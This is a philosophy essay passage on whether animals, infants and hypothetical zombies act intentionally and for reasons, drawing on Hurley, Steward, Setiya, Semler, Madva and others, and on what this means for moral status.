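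This change has some appeal. Davidson's carbon copier doesn't know that he is making ten copies, but he knows that someone needs ten. Pujols doesn't know that he is getting a hit, but he knows that the ball is coming towards him. Both have access to reasons for what they are doing, which may be why we so readily say that they do it intentionally. The drawback is that the access reading doesn't explain why it is so odd for a man who is sawing a plank to say that he didn't know he was. His answer would be good evidence that he had no reason for sawing it. But if he did have a reason, and had access to it, the access reading implies that he could have been sawing the plank intentionally without knowing it.

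### What the word "rational" excludes

Block requires information to be available for the *rational* control of action. This might seem to exclude non-rational agents. If a dog can't assess its reasons, one might think nothing it does is under rational control.

Block uses the word for a different purpose. He says in both versions of the article that he means it to exclude the sort of control that information has over a blindsight patient's guesses. He also says that pain plays a "rational role" in guiding what non-human animals do, because pains in different places call for different responses. A dog with a thorn in its paw licks that paw and keeps its weight off it. This is a sensible response to the pain, and the dog doesn't have to judge that it is.

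Hurley uses a similarly modest notion of rationality, on which an animal's preferences can be consistent or inconsistent even if the animal can't think about whether they are. She imagines rats that prefer sex to food, food to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to sex. These preferences are circular, so they violate a basic norm of rational choice, even if the rats can't notice that anything is wrong with them.

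The requirement that information be available as a *premise in reasoning* is harder to interpret. If reasoning means considering whether one thing supports another, non-rational agents can't do it. But it could also include what a cat does when it sees a bird at the far end of a wall and walks along the wall to reach it. Since Block attributes access consciousness to animals much simpler than chimpanzees, he presumably either means something closer to the second sense or thinks that creatures can belong to the cluster without fully meeting this condition.

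David Chalmers suggested defining access consciousness as direct availability for global control, without listing the kinds of control. Block objected that a slug might then qualify, because some of its representations could be available to control the few things it can do. He wanted a notion of access that would match phenomenal consciousness as closely as possible, and he thought one that included slugs would not. The access reading isn't meant to match phenomenal consciousness, so it would need a different reason to exclude the slug. For example, if a slug pulls back from salt in the same way whatever else it perceives or needs, then the salt causes it to pull back but isn't its reason for doing so.

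One could still argue that a fact is an agent's reason only if she *takes* it to be a reason. On this view, the bone may attract the dog and guide its digging, but it isn't the dog's reason for digging, because the dog has no view about what counts in favour of what. This would exclude all non-rational agents, but it is a claim about what it means to act for a reason, and Block's use of "rational" does not support it.

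## Whether acting for reasons takes concepts

If a fact can be an agent's reason only when she takes it to be one, the access reading rules out intentional action by dogs and infants as firmly as the conceptual reading does. To take the smell of a bone as a reason for digging, a dog would apparently need the idea of one thing counting in favour of another, which is harder to grasp than the idea of a bone. Under the access reading, dogs and infants can act intentionally only if they can act for reasons they can't conceptualise.

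### Blinking, digging and deciding

A fly heading for your eye is a good reason to shut the eye, and you do shut it because of the fly. But you blink by reflex, and you would blink even if someone had offered you money not to. A dog that digs because it smells a bone seems to do more than react by reflex. It wants the bone, digs to get it, and tries another spot if it hits concrete. Vashti, digging up her potatoes because a frost is coming, can also ask whether the frost is a good enough reason to spend the evening digging in the mud.

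We can therefore separate three demands that "acting for a reason" might involve:

- **Responding to a reason.** The agent does something because of a fact that does count in favour of doing it.
- **Acting for the reason.** The fact also makes the action appropriate from the agent's own point of view, given what she wants and perceives.
- **Recognising it as a reason.** The agent takes the fact to count in favour of the action, and acts because she does.

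Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, uses a similar distinction against Mark Rowlands, who argues that some animals act for moral reasons but aren't responsible for what they do. Ring replies that Rowlands's animals only respond to moral reasons, because acting for such a reason requires being able to track it. Suppose a dog lies down beside a crying child. If it would do the same beside a squeaking door, it isn't tracking the child's distress.

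Few philosophers would deny that animals respond to reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether an animal that can't do what Vashti does can still do more than blink at the fly.

### Islands of practical rationality

Hurley thinks an agent can act for reasons without having concepts. In her view, philosophers tend to miss this because they start with reasons for *belief*. Bill Brewer, for example, argues that to give a reason is to identify a premise from which something follows. On his account, for the reason to be the thinker's own, she must be in a mental state with that premise as its content, so she must have the concepts in it.

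Hurley is willing to suppose that this is right about belief, but she denies that reasons for action are just reasons to believe we should do something. If they were, she argues, it would be hard to see how there could be truths about conflicting reasons. Suppose Vashti has promised to be in two places at noon. Each promise is a reason, and the one she breaks remains a reason after she decides to keep the other. Evidence is different, because a forecast of rain no longer gives her any reason to believe it's raining once she looks outside and sees that it's dry.

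Hurley therefore asks what makes a reason for action the agent's own, and gives two conditions. One is *holism*, meaning that what the agent does depends on how her aims and perceptions combine. The other is that she can make *mistakes*, which requires a difference between choosing a bad means to one end and choosing a good means to another.

A thermostat shows why holism isn't enough. It turns the heating up or down, depending on conditions, to reach a set temperature. But if the room gets too hot, nothing in how the thermostat works makes this a failure to reach 20 degrees rather than a success in reaching 25. Hurley suggests that animals can make mistakes because they control their behaviour in more complex ways and because evolution has given their capacities functions, so what an animal does can differ from what it is supposed to do.

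She admits she has no conclusive argument for this, but she doubts that having concepts would solve the problem. Suppose someone works out that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C, but never reasons this way about which tree has more fruit. They may be failing to follow a general rule, or correctly following a narrower rule about rank. We can't determine which by saying that they have concepts.

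Norms of consistency don't seem to require concepts either. One of Hurley's imaginary rats has circular preferences. It would leave its food for a mate, leave the mate to escape a shock, and put up with the shock to get back to the food. Whichever it chose, it would prefer one of the others. It could have these preferences without combining the idea of food with other ideas.

If we saw a real rat behave like this, we might suppose that it had just become hungrier. Hurley accepts that other interpretations are always possible, but says the same is true of people. We can accuse anyone of inconsistency only if there are limits to what we may suppose they want. Otherwise we could always invent a preference that made their behaviour consistent.

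### Levers, sweets and rivals

Real rats have some of the flexibility that Hurley requires. Celia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argue that a rat presses a lever for food intentionally, because it presses less when pressing no longer produces food. Its approach to the feeding place doesn't adjust in this way and is only a conditioned response.

But lever pressing is inflexible in another way. When rats learn to associate sugar with nausea, they immediately approach the feeding place less, but they go on pressing the lever for sugar until they encounter it again, as if they had to be reminded that they no longer like it. So pressing is sensitive to what works but slow to reflect a change in what the rat wants. Approaching reflects that change immediately, though it isn't sensitive to what works. Hurley concludes that flexibility isn't all or nothing.

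Her best-known example is Sheba, a chimpanzee studied by Sarah Boysen. Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish, and Sheba got the rest. She kept pointing to the fuller dish, so she got fewer sweets. Boysen had already taught her the numerals 1 to 4. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, Sheba immediately began pointing to the smaller number more often than chance. When the sweets came back, she pointed to the fuller dish again.

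Hurley suggests that Sheba's reason to point to the smaller amount was available to her only when she was dealing with symbols. Another explanation is that she understood the rule all along but couldn't stop herself from reaching towards the sweets. In a later experiment, Boysen and her colleagues offered five chimpanzees a choice between a numeral and a dish of real sweets. If self-control were the problem, this choice should have been especially hard, but three of the five did as well as with numerals alone. Hurley takes this to favour her explanation, though she notes that later work with mixed pairs gave different results.

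Sheba is an awkward example of a creature without concepts. She had learned to use symbols, and she succeeded with the numerals without further training, so she had apparently carried over what she learned about the rule from the sweets. A creature with context-bound reasons is supposed to find it difficult to carry a rule from one situation to another.

Hurley's social examples fit her view better. Monkeys in the wild seem to work out from an early age who outranks whom, even for pairs they haven't seen together, but in the laboratory they need intensive training to make similar inferences about objects. Chimpanzees may use information about what others have seen only when competing with them. In one experiment, low-ranking chimpanzees more often went for food if a dominant rival hadn't seen where it was hidden. In another, a helper saw which of two boxes contained a reward, then left while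 someone switched the boxes. When the helper returned and pointed to the wrong box, the chimpanzees chose it, whereas children over five generally chose the correct one.

These results might have simpler explanations. A low-ranking chimpanzee may have learned that food isn't worth trying for if a particular rival was around when it was hidden. Hurley stresses that she needs only the possibility that reasons are tied to one kind of situation, and the experiments at least show what evidence for this would look like.

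People's reasoning can also depend heavily on context. Shown cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, very few people can work out that they must turn over D and 7 to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement. Hurley attributes this to our not always using the context-free concepts we have, and she suggests that language lets us carry reasoning from one context to another.

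One could say instead that a monkey that reasons about rank has a rudimentary concept of rank. Hurley regards this as mostly a matter of terminology. She accepts that an agent must be able to generalise a reason to *some* extent, and denies only that the agent must be able to generalise it to every subject it can think about. So on her view, acting for reasons doesn't require concepts if concepts must satisfy Evans's generality constraint. If rudimentary concepts count, acting for reasons does require concepts, but many animals have them.

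### Reasons outside the head

In *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals*, Glock (2019) defends the view that animals can act for reasons. He holds that reasons are objective conditions, so the reason Searle's cat has for waiting by the tree is that the bird is in it, which is a fact about the bird and not a state of the cat. Many philosophers think instead that an agent's reason consists of a belief and a desire. The cat would then have to believe that the bird is in the tree, and anyone who agrees with Davidson that beliefs require language will conclude that it has no reason for waiting there.

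He also distinguishes acting for reasons from reflecting on them. This seems right about abilities in general. Children speak grammatically for years before they can reflect on grammar, and they are following its rules, not just happening to conform to them.

Keil points out in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism* that Glock's argument depends on this objectivist theory of reasons. But even if the theory is true, it explains only what kind of thing a reason is. It can be an objective fact that a fly is heading for my eye without that fact being my reason for blinking. We still have to explain how the cat must be related to the fact that the bird is in the tree for that fact to be its reason for waiting. Hurley's two conditions are an attempt to explain this.

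In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2022) gives a different defence by questioning the standard causal theory, on which a movement is an action only if the right mental states cause it, usually beliefs and desires or intentions. If animals lack these states, the theory implies that they never act. Steward uses Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider crossing the ground. If a child tied strings to the spider's legs and worked them like a puppet's, the legs might move in the same way, but the spider would no longer be moving them. We can see this difference without deciding whether spiders have beliefs. People also do things that they don't intend or even want to do, such as fiddling absent-mindedly with their jewellery.

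In place of the causal theory, Steward suggests that agents have the power to *settle* some of what happens. When a cow wanders across a field, the past may not determine exactly how and when it moves. But the temperature and acidity of the water may completely determine how a paramecium, a single-celled creature, moves. If so, the paramecium has nothing to settle and isn't an agent. Steward acknowledges that this view needs an account of how something can be neither determined nor a matter of chance.

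Steward's argument supports animal agency, but not necessarily the access reading. Someone fiddling with a necklace may settle how her fingers move without having any reason to move them. Setiya makes a related complaint about Frankfurt's spider in *Ant-I-Intellectualism*. If a doctor taps my knee, I move my leg, whereas if she lifts my leg, she moves it. This contrast is much like the one between the spider and the puppet, but a reflex kick isn't the sort of action we are trying to understand.

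### Taking a fact as a reason

John McDowell can accept much of this. He allows that an animal running from danger is responding to what is, in an obvious sense, a reason to run. But he thinks rational agents respond to reasons *as such*, and so can step back from an urge to run and ask whether they should. Christine Korsgaard, who develops Kant's view of agency, makes a similar distinction. As Kohler (2021) explains, she thinks animals, unlike plants, guide their movements by how they represent the world, but only people can weigh reasons and choose between them.

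One argument that acting for a reason requires recognition is that reasons come with standards. Steward quotes Robert Brandom's view that rational beings "ought to have reasons for what they do". We can say that a blackbird ought to choose a stronger branch if its nest is to stay up, but we don't ask it for a justification or an excuse. We can train a dog to do something differently, but arguably we can't get it to *see* that the new way is better.

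This shows that animals aren't answerable for their reasons, but they could still have them. We don't ask a two-year-old to justify what she does either, yet she may be pulling the cat's tail for a reason, such as to make it let go of her toy.

A second argument is that a fact seems to be a reason only for observers unless the agent recognises it as one. But it is unclear what recognising a reason involves. Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, count someone as responding reflectively to a reason if she grasps it as favouring an action and acts, or tries to act, because of this. They add that she needn't apply the concept of favouring, since hardly any adult does so explicitly. The facts need only attract her to the action in a way that competently tracks what they favour.

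This is a problem for the neo-Kantian. If recognising a reason means judging that it favours the action, people seldom do it. If it means being competently attracted to the right action, it is much less obvious that dogs can't do it.

Hurley describes a virtuous woman who jumps into a river because a child is drowning. If she jumped because virtue required it and she wanted to be virtuous, she would be acting for a different and less admirable reason. The example is a weaker objection than it looks to McDowell's requirement that agents think about reasons, because seeing the child's danger as a reason to jump isn't the same as jumping in order to be virtuous.

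Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó argue that some animals can recognise reasons even in a demanding sense. Their argument concerns evidence about evidence. If a friend tells me that it's raining and I then learn that she is unreliable, I have less reason to believe her, though her unreliability doesn't show that it's dry. Melis and Monsó hold that I can respond to this only if I can evaluate my evidence. They cite an experiment in which a person reliably pointed dogs to the container with food, then sometimes pointed to an empty one, then became reliable again. In the last stage, the dogs tended not to follow that person's pointing but did follow a stranger's.

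Niederl and Virányi sympathise with the conclusion but think this evidence can't support it. The dogs had gone to containers that turned out to be empty, so they may simply have stopped associating that person's pointing with food. They argue that to test whether animals can evaluate evidence, we have to find out how the animals respond without first giving them many such disappointments.

Niederl and Virányi suggest a different test. An animal learns separately that two tunnels lead to food, that one is transparent and the other opaque, and that a certain person competes with it for food. Then, for the first time, it has to choose a tunnel while the competitor is watching. A tunnel's being opaque normally makes no difference, but the competitor's presence makes it a reason to choose that tunnel. If the animal chose the opaque tunnel at once, they think it would be responding to a change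 in what the facts favour.

Such a result might not persuade McDowell. The animal may simply see the opaque tunnel as a way to get the food without losing it. It would then be combining an aim with what it perceives, as Hurley's holism requires. The result would be good evidence that the animal was acting for a reason, but not that it recognised the reason as one.

### Purposive action and full intentional action

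A popular compromise is that animals act *purposively*, while only reflective agents act intentionally in the full sense. Velleman, for example, distinguishes purposive activity from full-blooded action. This lets us treat a stalking cat differently from a falling stone without saying that the cat does what Vashti does.

The compromise depends on what "purposive" means. If it means only that the behaviour serves some purpose, then roots growing towards water are purposive too, and the compromise seems to offer too little to make the cat an agent. But it might mean that the animal has an aim and chooses means to it based on what it perceives. The compromise then seems to offer enough to make the cat an agent that acts for reasons. If such a cat walks along a wall because there is a bird at the other end, it is hard to see why the bird's presence would not be its reason.

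It can also lead to a contradiction. Some philosophers hold that intentional agents are those that can act for reasons, that animals can't do this, and that animals are still intentional agents of a lesser kind because they act purposively. They have to give up one of these claims. Calling animals agents but not *intentional* agents would avoid the contradiction, but it would still exclude them from intentional agency.

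If acting intentionally in the full sense required assessing one's reasons, much of what people do wouldn't count either. Someone stirring soup or driving home on a familiar road isn't usually assessing her reasons. A defender could say that she acts intentionally in the full sense because she *could* assess them. On a transformative view of reason, this ability affects everything she does. But then the difference between her stirring and a chimpanzee's use of a stick to reach a banana lies in what else each can do, and perhaps not in how either is acting now.

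The distinction is clearer if we say that purposive agents act for reasons and full agents also recognise them as reasons. Hurley could accept this, and would then disagree with the defender of the compromise mainly about which agents to call intentional. On the access reading, purposive agents would already be acting intentionally.

### Where an ant would fall

The differences between these views are easiest to see with a simple animal. Suppose an ant is following a scent trail and carrying a grain of sand to build up its nest.

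| View | What it requires | Whether the ant qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Steward on agency | Settling some of its own movements | Yes, unless its surroundings and instincts settle everything |
| Hurley on acting for reasons | Flexible means and ends, and the possibility of mistakes | Only if it adjusts when its usual behaviour stops working |
| Glock on acting for reasons | The abilities of "higher animals" | Probably not |
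| McDowell on rational agency | Responding to reasons as such | No |
| Setiya on intentional action | Knowing what it is doing | Possibly, even if it has no reasons |

Singh (2017) concludes in *Do Ants Do Things for Reasons?* that the question has no easy answer. On Hurley's view, part of the answer would have to come from experiments. We could make the trail lead the ant away from the nest. If the ant kept following it however often this happened, the scent would explain the ant's route but would not be its reason for taking it. If someone dabs a healthy ant with the smell of a dead one and another ant carries it to the refuse heap, something has gone wrong, given what this behaviour is for. But if the smell always has this effect, the ant that did the carrying fails Hurley's requirement of holism, so this may be a malfunction rather than a mistake about what it has reason to do.

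Unlike the other views, Setiya's separates acting intentionally from acting for reasons. He leaves open whether ants know anything. But if they represent the world at all, he thinks, they probably represent some of what they are doing, and these representations may guide them as practical knowledge guides us. An ant might know that it is moving a grain of sand without knowing why. Moving the sand helps to build the nest, but this would be only a biological purpose, not the ant's own.

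Setiya thinks that to act for a reason, we must take the reason to *explain* what we are doing, but we needn't see it as a good one. You can know that you are watching television to avoid your work without thinking that this is a good idea. Taking a reason to explain an action is easier than judging that the action is justified, but it still requires a thought about why one is acting, which the ant and perhaps the dog don't have. On his view, a dog could be digging intentionally and know that it is digging, even though the bone isn't its reason for digging.

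The access reading implies the reverse. On this reading, a dog can dig intentionally because there is a bone in the ground, even if it doesn't know that it is digging, but an ant that knows it is moving sand and has no reason to move it does not act intentionally. Such an ant would be a little like Anscombe's doodler, except that the doodler has access to considerations that could make him stop. If nothing the ant could perceive or want would make it put down the sand, it is doubtful that its knowledge alone would make its action intentional.

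## Whether access without experience is enough, and what follows for moral status

Few of these claims about the ant depend on whether it feels anything. The access reading doesn't mention feelings either. It concerns what a dog can do with the information that there is a bone in the ground, not what the bone smells like to the dog. We usually assume that the dog has both access and experience, so we don't need to separate them. Philosophers separate them by imagining a *zombie*, a being that works exactly as a human being does but has no experiences. If Vashti had a zombie twin, the twin would turn down the gas when the milk boiled over and tell her daughter to keep back, but there would be nothing it was like for her to see the milk or worry about the child.

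On the access reading, the twin turns down the gas intentionally, because the fact that the milk is boiling over is available to her in every way it is available to Vashti. Anyone who finds this hard to believe must either hold that acting intentionally also requires experience or show that the twin doesn't have reasons.

*Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) discusses theories on which information enters experience by becoming available to the mind as a whole. If one of these theories is true, such a twin may be as impossible as water without hydrogen. But we could still ask whether Vashti has a reason to turn down the gas because she has access to the fact about the milk or because of what it is like for her to see it.

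### Belief, desire and intention without experience

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a being without experience could act intentionally. She imagines that we want to build a robot that is a moral agent but can't give it experiences. She assumes the robot would need access consciousness. The standard causal theory explains intentional action in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, so she considers whether each requires experience.

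Beliefs are the easiest case. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and this belief is part of why she brings her passport when she travels to Zurich. There doesn't seem to be anything it is like to believe this, and she may not think about it at all. Philosophers have explained belief as a kind of inner representation, a pattern of behaviour, or a state with certain causes and effects, and none of these explanations refers to experience.

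Desires are harder, because wanting something often feels like something. But Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. One might object that she wants the marker only as a means to something else, and that she must feel a desire for that further end. Semler answers that her further aim may be to share her knowledge, which is abstract and needn't involve a feeling either. Even if she eventually feels fulfilled, that feeling needn't be part of wanting the marker.

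Similarly, when Ambre intends to raise her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but this is a feeling of the arm, not of the intention. If intending is having a plan, it has more to do with working out means to ends than with feelings. Semler concludes that a being without experience could act for reasons. For example, it could pick up the phone because it wants to chat and believes its friend is calling.

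However, Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre all have experiences. The examples show that there may be nothing it is like to have a particular belief or desire, but not that someone who had never experienced anything could have beliefs and desires. Nobody could learn a first language from a dictionary alone, because it defines words only by other words. Some philosophers think mental states are similar, and that all of them get their content, directly or indirectly, from conscious states. If so, Kaitlyn's belief is about Switzerland only because of its connections with her experiences, and a zombie would have no beliefs.

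Mogensen mentions this view but notes the familiar objection that cognitive science relies heavily on representations unconnected with consciousness. Unless we accept the view, we have no obvious reason to deny that the twin has beliefs. Semler considers a similar worry, that moral understanding requires at least some conscious experience. She admits that her answer is partly speculative, because no existing being understands morality without being conscious.

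### Seeing that it has snowed

A being without experience might have beliefs but no justification for them. Mogensen draws an argument for this from the philosopher Declan Smithies and others. If I look out and see the garden covered in snow, I am justified in believing that it has snowed. Intuitively, this has something to do with what it is like for me to see the snow and how my experience presents it to me. By contrast, a patient with blindsight doesn't seem to be justified in believing that there is an object in his blind field, even if he can reliably detect it by guessing. So if Vashti's twin has no experiences, her belief that the milk is boiling over is true and reliable but unjustified.

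Mogensen is inclined to think that *all* our basic beliefs depend on conscious states for their justification. He recognises that this is more controversial than the claim about perception, but the narrower claim is enough for most purposes, since it is hard to imagine an agent that never needs to rely on perception.

He also mentions another argument by Smithies. If we must always be in a position to know what we have justification to believe, our justification must depend on states that we can always know about, and only states suitably related to experience seem to qualify. But this assumes that such states are luminous. Williamson argued that no mental states are, and Piñeros Glasscock adapted his argument to the case of Sisyphus. Smithies has replied to Williamson, but the argument from perception avoids this dispute.

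Blindsight is of limited help here, because an ordinary patient lacks access as well as experience. The superblindsighter is a better test, since the information that there is an X simply comes to him. If he has found that such thoughts are usually right, he seems to be justified in believing this one, but his justification then comes from their track record. The first time it happened, he would have had good reason to be suspicious. Someone who sees an X doesn't need a track record, which suggests that experience contributes something. But the superblindsighter may be suspicious only because he knows what it is like to see normally. A zombie has nothing to compare her perceptions with, so she would trust them as readily as we trust ours.

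Others would say that the twin's beliefs are justified because she forms them reliably. Mogensen suggests that this may be true in one sense. We can ask whether a *belief* is justified, which may depend on its reliability, or whether a *person* is justified in holding it, which tells us whether she is rational. He thinks experience could be necessary for the second kind of justification even if it isn't for the first. The twin might then know that the milk is boiling over without being rational in believing it. If Hyman is right that knowing a fact is being able to use it as a reason, she could still have a reason to turn down the gas.

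### From unjustified beliefs to reasons for action

People often act for reasons when their beliefs are unjustified. A gambler who has seen six blacks in a row may bet on red because he thinks that red is due. His belief is unjustified and a poor reason for betting, but he is betting intentionally, and we can understand why. So even if the twin's belief is unjustified, she may still have a reason for turning down the gas. At most, it follows that she isn't fully rational in doing so. This weaker conclusion is closer to what Mogensen needs, because he is asking what autonomy requires, and he thinks of an autonomous agent as a rational one.

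A more direct argument concerns desires. Mogensen discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't enjoy doing this or think any good will come of it. His disposition may explain why he turns on a particular radio, but it doesn't make doing so sensible, even from his own point of view. Quinn thought the man lacked a belief that there was something good about turning on radios. Smithies thinks he lacks a disposition to have pleasant or unpleasant feelings of desire. Mogensen argues that either such a belief or such a disposition to have feelings could make an action intelligible.

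These answers have different implications for dogs and zombies. A dog presumably feels a desire for the bone but may have no beliefs about what is good, so it meets Smithies's requirement but may not meet Quinn's. The zombie twin believes that it is good to keep children away from boiling milk but feels nothing, so she meets Quinn's requirement but not Smithies's. Mogensen's view seems to allow that both have reasons for what they do.

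According to Mogensen, Smithies objects that beliefs about what is good can't make an action intelligible because they need justification themselves. Mogensen replies that we could require them to be justified, and that feelings may not be the only source of justification. But if all justification ultimately comes from conscious states, as he is inclined to think, the twin's beliefs about what is good aren't justified either. Together, his suggestions would then imply that nothing she does makes sense from her own point of view. He doesn't draw this conclusion, and the gambler's case is a reason to avoid it, since his bet makes sense to him even though his belief is unjustified.

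The disposition of the man with the radios has no connection with anything else he wants, so he may also lack something other than a feeling or a belief about what is good. The twin wants to save the milk because she needs it for breakfast, but she would let it boil over if her daughter were about to fall off a chair. Hurley requires this sort of flexibility of an agent with reasons of her own. It seems enough for acting for a reason, though perhaps not for being justified in doing so.

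### Whether we could blame a zombie

Neil Levy argued in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that access is the only kind of consciousness we need to be morally responsible. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, sets out his reasoning as follows:

1. A zombie has no experiences.
2. Whatever we can do, a zombie can do too.
3. Some of the things we can do, such as weighing reasons and controlling ourselves, are enough to make us morally responsible.
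4. So a zombie can do enough to be morally responsible.
5. So a being can be morally responsible without having any experiences.

Madva objects that the second premise assumes what Levy has to prove. The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that our practice of holding people responsible depends on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Madva argues that these attitudes partly consist of feelings, so zombies can't have them. If a zombie shouts that she will never forgive you, she doesn't feel resentment.

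To support this, Madva describes Zed, who has short periods in which he feels nothing but behaves exactly as usual. During one of these periods, Zed tells an old friend, with tears in his eyes, how deeply sorry he is. The friend later learns that Zed felt nothing at the time, and might feel cheated and want to have the conversation again. Madva doubts that Zed has apologised at all.

Zed nevertheless seems to have chosen his words intentionally, and to have done so because he had treated his friend badly. Responsibility and intentional action have different conditions, so Levy could be wrong about what responsibility requires and the access reading could still be right about intentional action. Madva also cites a study in which people tended to think that humanlike machines without sensations would lack free will and wouldn't be responsible for acting badly. But this doesn't show whether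 they thought the machines could act on purpose.

Madva also doubts whether a zombie could understand what a reason is without knowing what it is like to take something as a reason. This doubt is more relevant to the access reading, and it would be a problem if we could act only for reasons that we recognise as reasons. But Semler gives an example in which recognising a reason doesn't seem to require a feeling. Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that won't. To recognise the injury as a reason, he has to count it against going the short way. People often feel something when they weigh such considerations, but they can also weigh them without feeling anything in particular.

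Madva distinguishes being a responsible agent at all from being responsible for a particular action. We may not need to feel anything in particular each time we do something blameworthy, but Madva thinks that someone who could *never* feel anything wouldn't be a member of the moral community. Semler denies that even this capacity to feel is necessary, and the disagreement is hard to settle. As Madva admits, Levy thinks experience can't matter because it makes no difference to what we do, while a follower of Strawson thinks it must make a difference because it so obviously matters.

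### What experience contributes to control

Even if a zombie could act as we do, experience might play an important part in how humans control their actions. Shepherd (2015) calls control conscious in *Conscious Control over Action* when conscious states or processes make a critical difference to it. Roughly, this means that the agent's behaviour matches her intentions more closely with their help than without it. He distinguishes planning an action from carrying it out. When Peter Pan fights Captain Hook, he may plan to trick Hook into leaving his left side open. He carries out the plan by ducking and lunging, but if Hook wounds him, Peter may have to abandon the plan and escape.

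Some philosophers and scientists think that conscious vision contributes much less to action than we suppose. A patient, DF, couldn't tell which way a slot was facing, but when asked to post a letter through it, she turned her wrist to the correct angle. Healthy people can also adjust their movements without relying on what they consciously see. If one of two equal discs is surrounded by small circles and the other by large ones, people judge the first disc to be larger, but when they reach for the discs, they open their fingers to the right width for each.

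Shepherd replies that we never seemed to be conscious of such fine adjustments in the first place. He also argues that we often need to revise our plans while carrying them out. In one experiment, people hit a ball towards a target that formed part of a visual illusion. When the researchers changed the illusion after the movement had begun, the speed of the hit changed to match where the target now seemed to be. In another, experienced golfers attempted five-foot putts until they missed, after an average of 23 successes. They kept their gaze fixed for more than 800 milliseconds on successful putts, but for only 560 on misses. Shepherd suggests that consciously focusing on the ball may help golfers to control the stroke.

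These results are some evidence that conscious states help people to act well. But someone who consciously sees a target normally has access to where it is as well as an experience of it, and we can't tell from the experiments which of these improves her control. A steady gaze is also not a direct sign of experience, since a zombie golfer would look at the ball for just as long and miss no more often.

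When we lift a heavy weight, Shepherd thinks, we feel the strain in our muscles and also experience ourselves directing effort towards lifting it. In *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, he argues more boldly that the brain activity underlying this experience of *trying* isn't distinct from the activity underlying the trying itself. If he is right, the experience doesn't merely inform us that we are trying, but plays a causal role in some human actions. He doesn't claim that trying always involves such an experience, so his view doesn't make it a requirement for every action. On a long walk, for example, our legs may seem to move more or less by themselves while we think about something else.

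### Whom an agency account would protect

A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that we can wrong it. Many philosophers think that moral status requires *sentience*, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Wilcox (2020) proposes in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status* that the capacity for intentional action is both necessary and sufficient for moral status. If he is right, any requirement for acting intentionally is also a requirement for moral status. The table applies his account to each reading of the knowledge condition, setting aside for now his view that all agents are sentient.

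| Agent | Conceptual reading | Self-representation reading | Access reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult human being | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A one-year-old without concepts | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| A cat stalking a bird | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| An ant carrying sand | Not protected | Possibly protected | Protected only if it acts flexibly |
| Vashti's zombie twin | Protected if she has thoughts | Protected unless her self-representation must be conscious | Protected if she has reasons |

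If the conceptual reading is true, it is better to conclude that moral status doesn't require the capacity for intentional action than to accept the terrible result that a baby who can feel pain has no moral status. Hurting a baby is wrong because it causes her pain, whether or not she pulls the blanket intentionally. But her moral status isn't a good argument against the conceptual reading, because we can't find out what a baby knows by considering how we ought to treat her.

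Wilcox tries to avoid such results by arguing that all sentient beings are agents. He relies on theories that say an experience is pleasant only if we want it for its own sake. A cherry grower who tastes a cherry only to find out whether it is ripe gets no pleasure from satisfying *that* desire. So a sentient being must have desires. To act on them, it also needs beliefs or something that does the same job, such as a *cognitive map*. We use such a map when we can go straight to something in a messy office but couldn't tell anyone where it is. Wilcox cites evidence that rats, birds and fish have cognitive maps too. He thinks a map and a desire can together give an animal a reason, and that an animal that can act on its reasons acts intentionally.

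He adds that an agent may lack cognitive access to her reasons. A professional tennis player responds to so many considerations during a match that she can't list them all afterwards. This is compatible with the access reading, because she does have access to how the ball is moving and where her opponent is standing. She can't work out later that these were her reasons for playing a particular shot, but the access reading doesn't require her to.

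The argument works best if we accept something like the access reading. A defender of the conceptual reading would deny that acting on a desire and a cognitive map is enough for acting intentionally. It is also doubtful that every sentient being can act in this way. We can imagine a creature fixed to the sea bed that feels a faint, constant ache and can do nothing about it. It may want the ache to stop, but it has no map of its surroundings and no use for one, so it seems to be sentient without being an agent.

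Wilcox also argues in the other direction, that all agents are sentient. I may want to open the fridge only because I want food, but I couldn't be motivated to do anything unless I wanted something for its own sake. He then says that satisfying such a desire produces pleasant feelings, so every agent can have them. This last step doesn't follow from the theories of pleasure he relies on. Those theories make desire necessary for pleasure, but a being could have a desire without being able to feel pleasure when it is satisfied. If Semler is right about desire, Vashti's twin could want her daughter's safety for its own sake and feel nothing when her daughter is safe.

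If some agents aren't sentient, Wilcox has to decide whether they have moral status. He argues that agents matter because satisfying or frustrating their desires affects how well their lives go. But he also says that nothing can be good or bad for cars and daffodils because they have no subjective experience. The twin has desires but no experiences. Wilcox could grant her moral status because of her desires or deny it because she has no experiences, but if he denies it, agency isn't sufficient for moral status.

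Wilcox's account also has consequences for animals that are clearly sentient. He thinks we owe agents some freedom to make their own choices, even when interfering would make their lives go better. Suppose we keep a cat indoors because it is safer there. If the cat is happy and healthy, someone who cares only about its welfare may see nothing wrong with this. On Wilcox's account, we are still overriding the cat's choices and need a good enough reason. But this is true only if the cat is an agent, so it matters whether it does things like stalking birds intentionally.

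### Welfare and autonomy as separate grounds

Mogensen thinks a being can have moral status either because its life can go well or badly *for it*, or because it is autonomous. He follows Quinn in distinguishing duties to promote others' welfare from duties to respect their authority over their own lives. For example, even if you think a vegan friend needs protein, it would be wrong to slip meat into her stew. It would be just as wrong if she avoided meat for moral reasons rather than to make her life better. So respecting her choices involves more than respecting her view of what is good for her.

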